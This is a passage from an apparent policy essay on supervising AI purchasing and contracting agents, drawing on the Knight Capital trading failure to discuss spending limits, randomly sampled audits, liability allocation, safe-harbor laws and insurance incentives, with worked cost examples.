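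Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight was already bound by its software's trades and had an enormous financial incentive to prevent erroneous ones, but neither that incentive nor the market access rule had produced adequate safeguards. According to the SEC, Knight had mostly used its own reviews to list existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

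The case supports automatic limits better than the threat of a fine for not having them. A regulator would do more good by testing the limits before anything went wrong. An inspector can send a test order that is too large and see whether the system blocks it, which is much easier than finding out how carefully someone reads.

### Combining limits with sampled audits

A firm can meet a requirement to have limits by setting them uselessly high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business. Other firms couldn't show why their limits were reasonable, or lacked proper procedures for changing them during the day. A user of a purchasing agent could likewise make a limit useless by setting it at $50,000 for an office that spends $200 a month, or by raising it whenever the agent reached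 it.

Even a sensible limit won't stop an agent from ordering the wrong $30 cartridge, but a firm with many orders can catch such errors by auditing a random sample. Suppose its agent places 1,000 orders a month with a 1% error rate, and a faulty update raises the rate to 10%. Each month the firm spends $50 checking 50 randomly chosen orders, catches 70% of the errors in them, and investigates if it finds two or more. It has about an 87% chance of noticing the change in the first month, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month when the error rate is still 1%. Noticing the change is valuable because the update raises the agent's monthly waste from $800 to $8,000.

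A law could give some protection from liability to a firm that sets a limit on its software agent and audits a random sample of the agent's orders. To earn it, the firm would have to prove that the limit was in force, that the sample was random and that it acted on what it found. The firm could cheat by choosing easy orders to audit, so somebody else should draw the sample, such as the agent's provider or a payment company.

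The user should normally bear losses within the spending limit, since she chose it. The seller should bear losses above the limit only if it could have known about the limit. Kolt discusses identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. If these identifiers also carried the spending limit, a seller's system could automatically reject an excessive order. If the agent broke a limit that the seller couldn't see, the provider is the better party to pay, because it built the control that failed. Kolt would generally allocate liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it, and a large provider often meets both criteria.

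Desai and Riedl raise the possibility of "safe harbor" laws, which would instead protect a provider that could show, by passing rigorous tests, that it had followed best practice. One test might check that a shopping agent doesn't favour sellers in which its provider has a financial interest. Such laws would reward better agents directly, whether or not users pay attention. But a provider would know exactly what the tests covered, and once it had passed them it would have little legal reason to improve further.

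### What an insurer could reward

Insurance can weaken or strengthen supervision, depending on its terms. Herbosch would consider compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread part of the harm from AI, because some of AI's benefits, such as safer roads, go to people who don't pay for them. If a policy covered every wrong ink order in full, the owner would have no financial reason to check. If she had to pay the first $50 of each loss, she would have barely enough reason to check at a 3% error rate, as she would if the law capped her liability at $50.

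Insurance could do more good for users who can't pay for their agents' mistakes. The firm in the earlier example has $20,000 in assets, and its agent makes a $100,000 error once in a thousand contracts. A $30 check prevents $70 of expected loss, but without insurance the firm gains only $14 from it. If the law made the firm insure the other $80,000, an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out would charge $80 per contract without the check and $24 with it. The firm would then gain the $56 discount plus its own $14, for a total of $70, which is more than the check costs.

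The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm is really checking. The insurer would do better to test the firm's reviewers with planted errors during the policy, and raise the premium if they miss too many, than to refuse to pay after a loss because nobody had read the contract. Refusing would leave the other party unpaid, which the compulsory insurance was meant to prevent. A cap on the loss the agent can commit the firm to would be easier to verify. If the cap were $20,000, the insurer would have nothing to cover and could drop the $80 charge.
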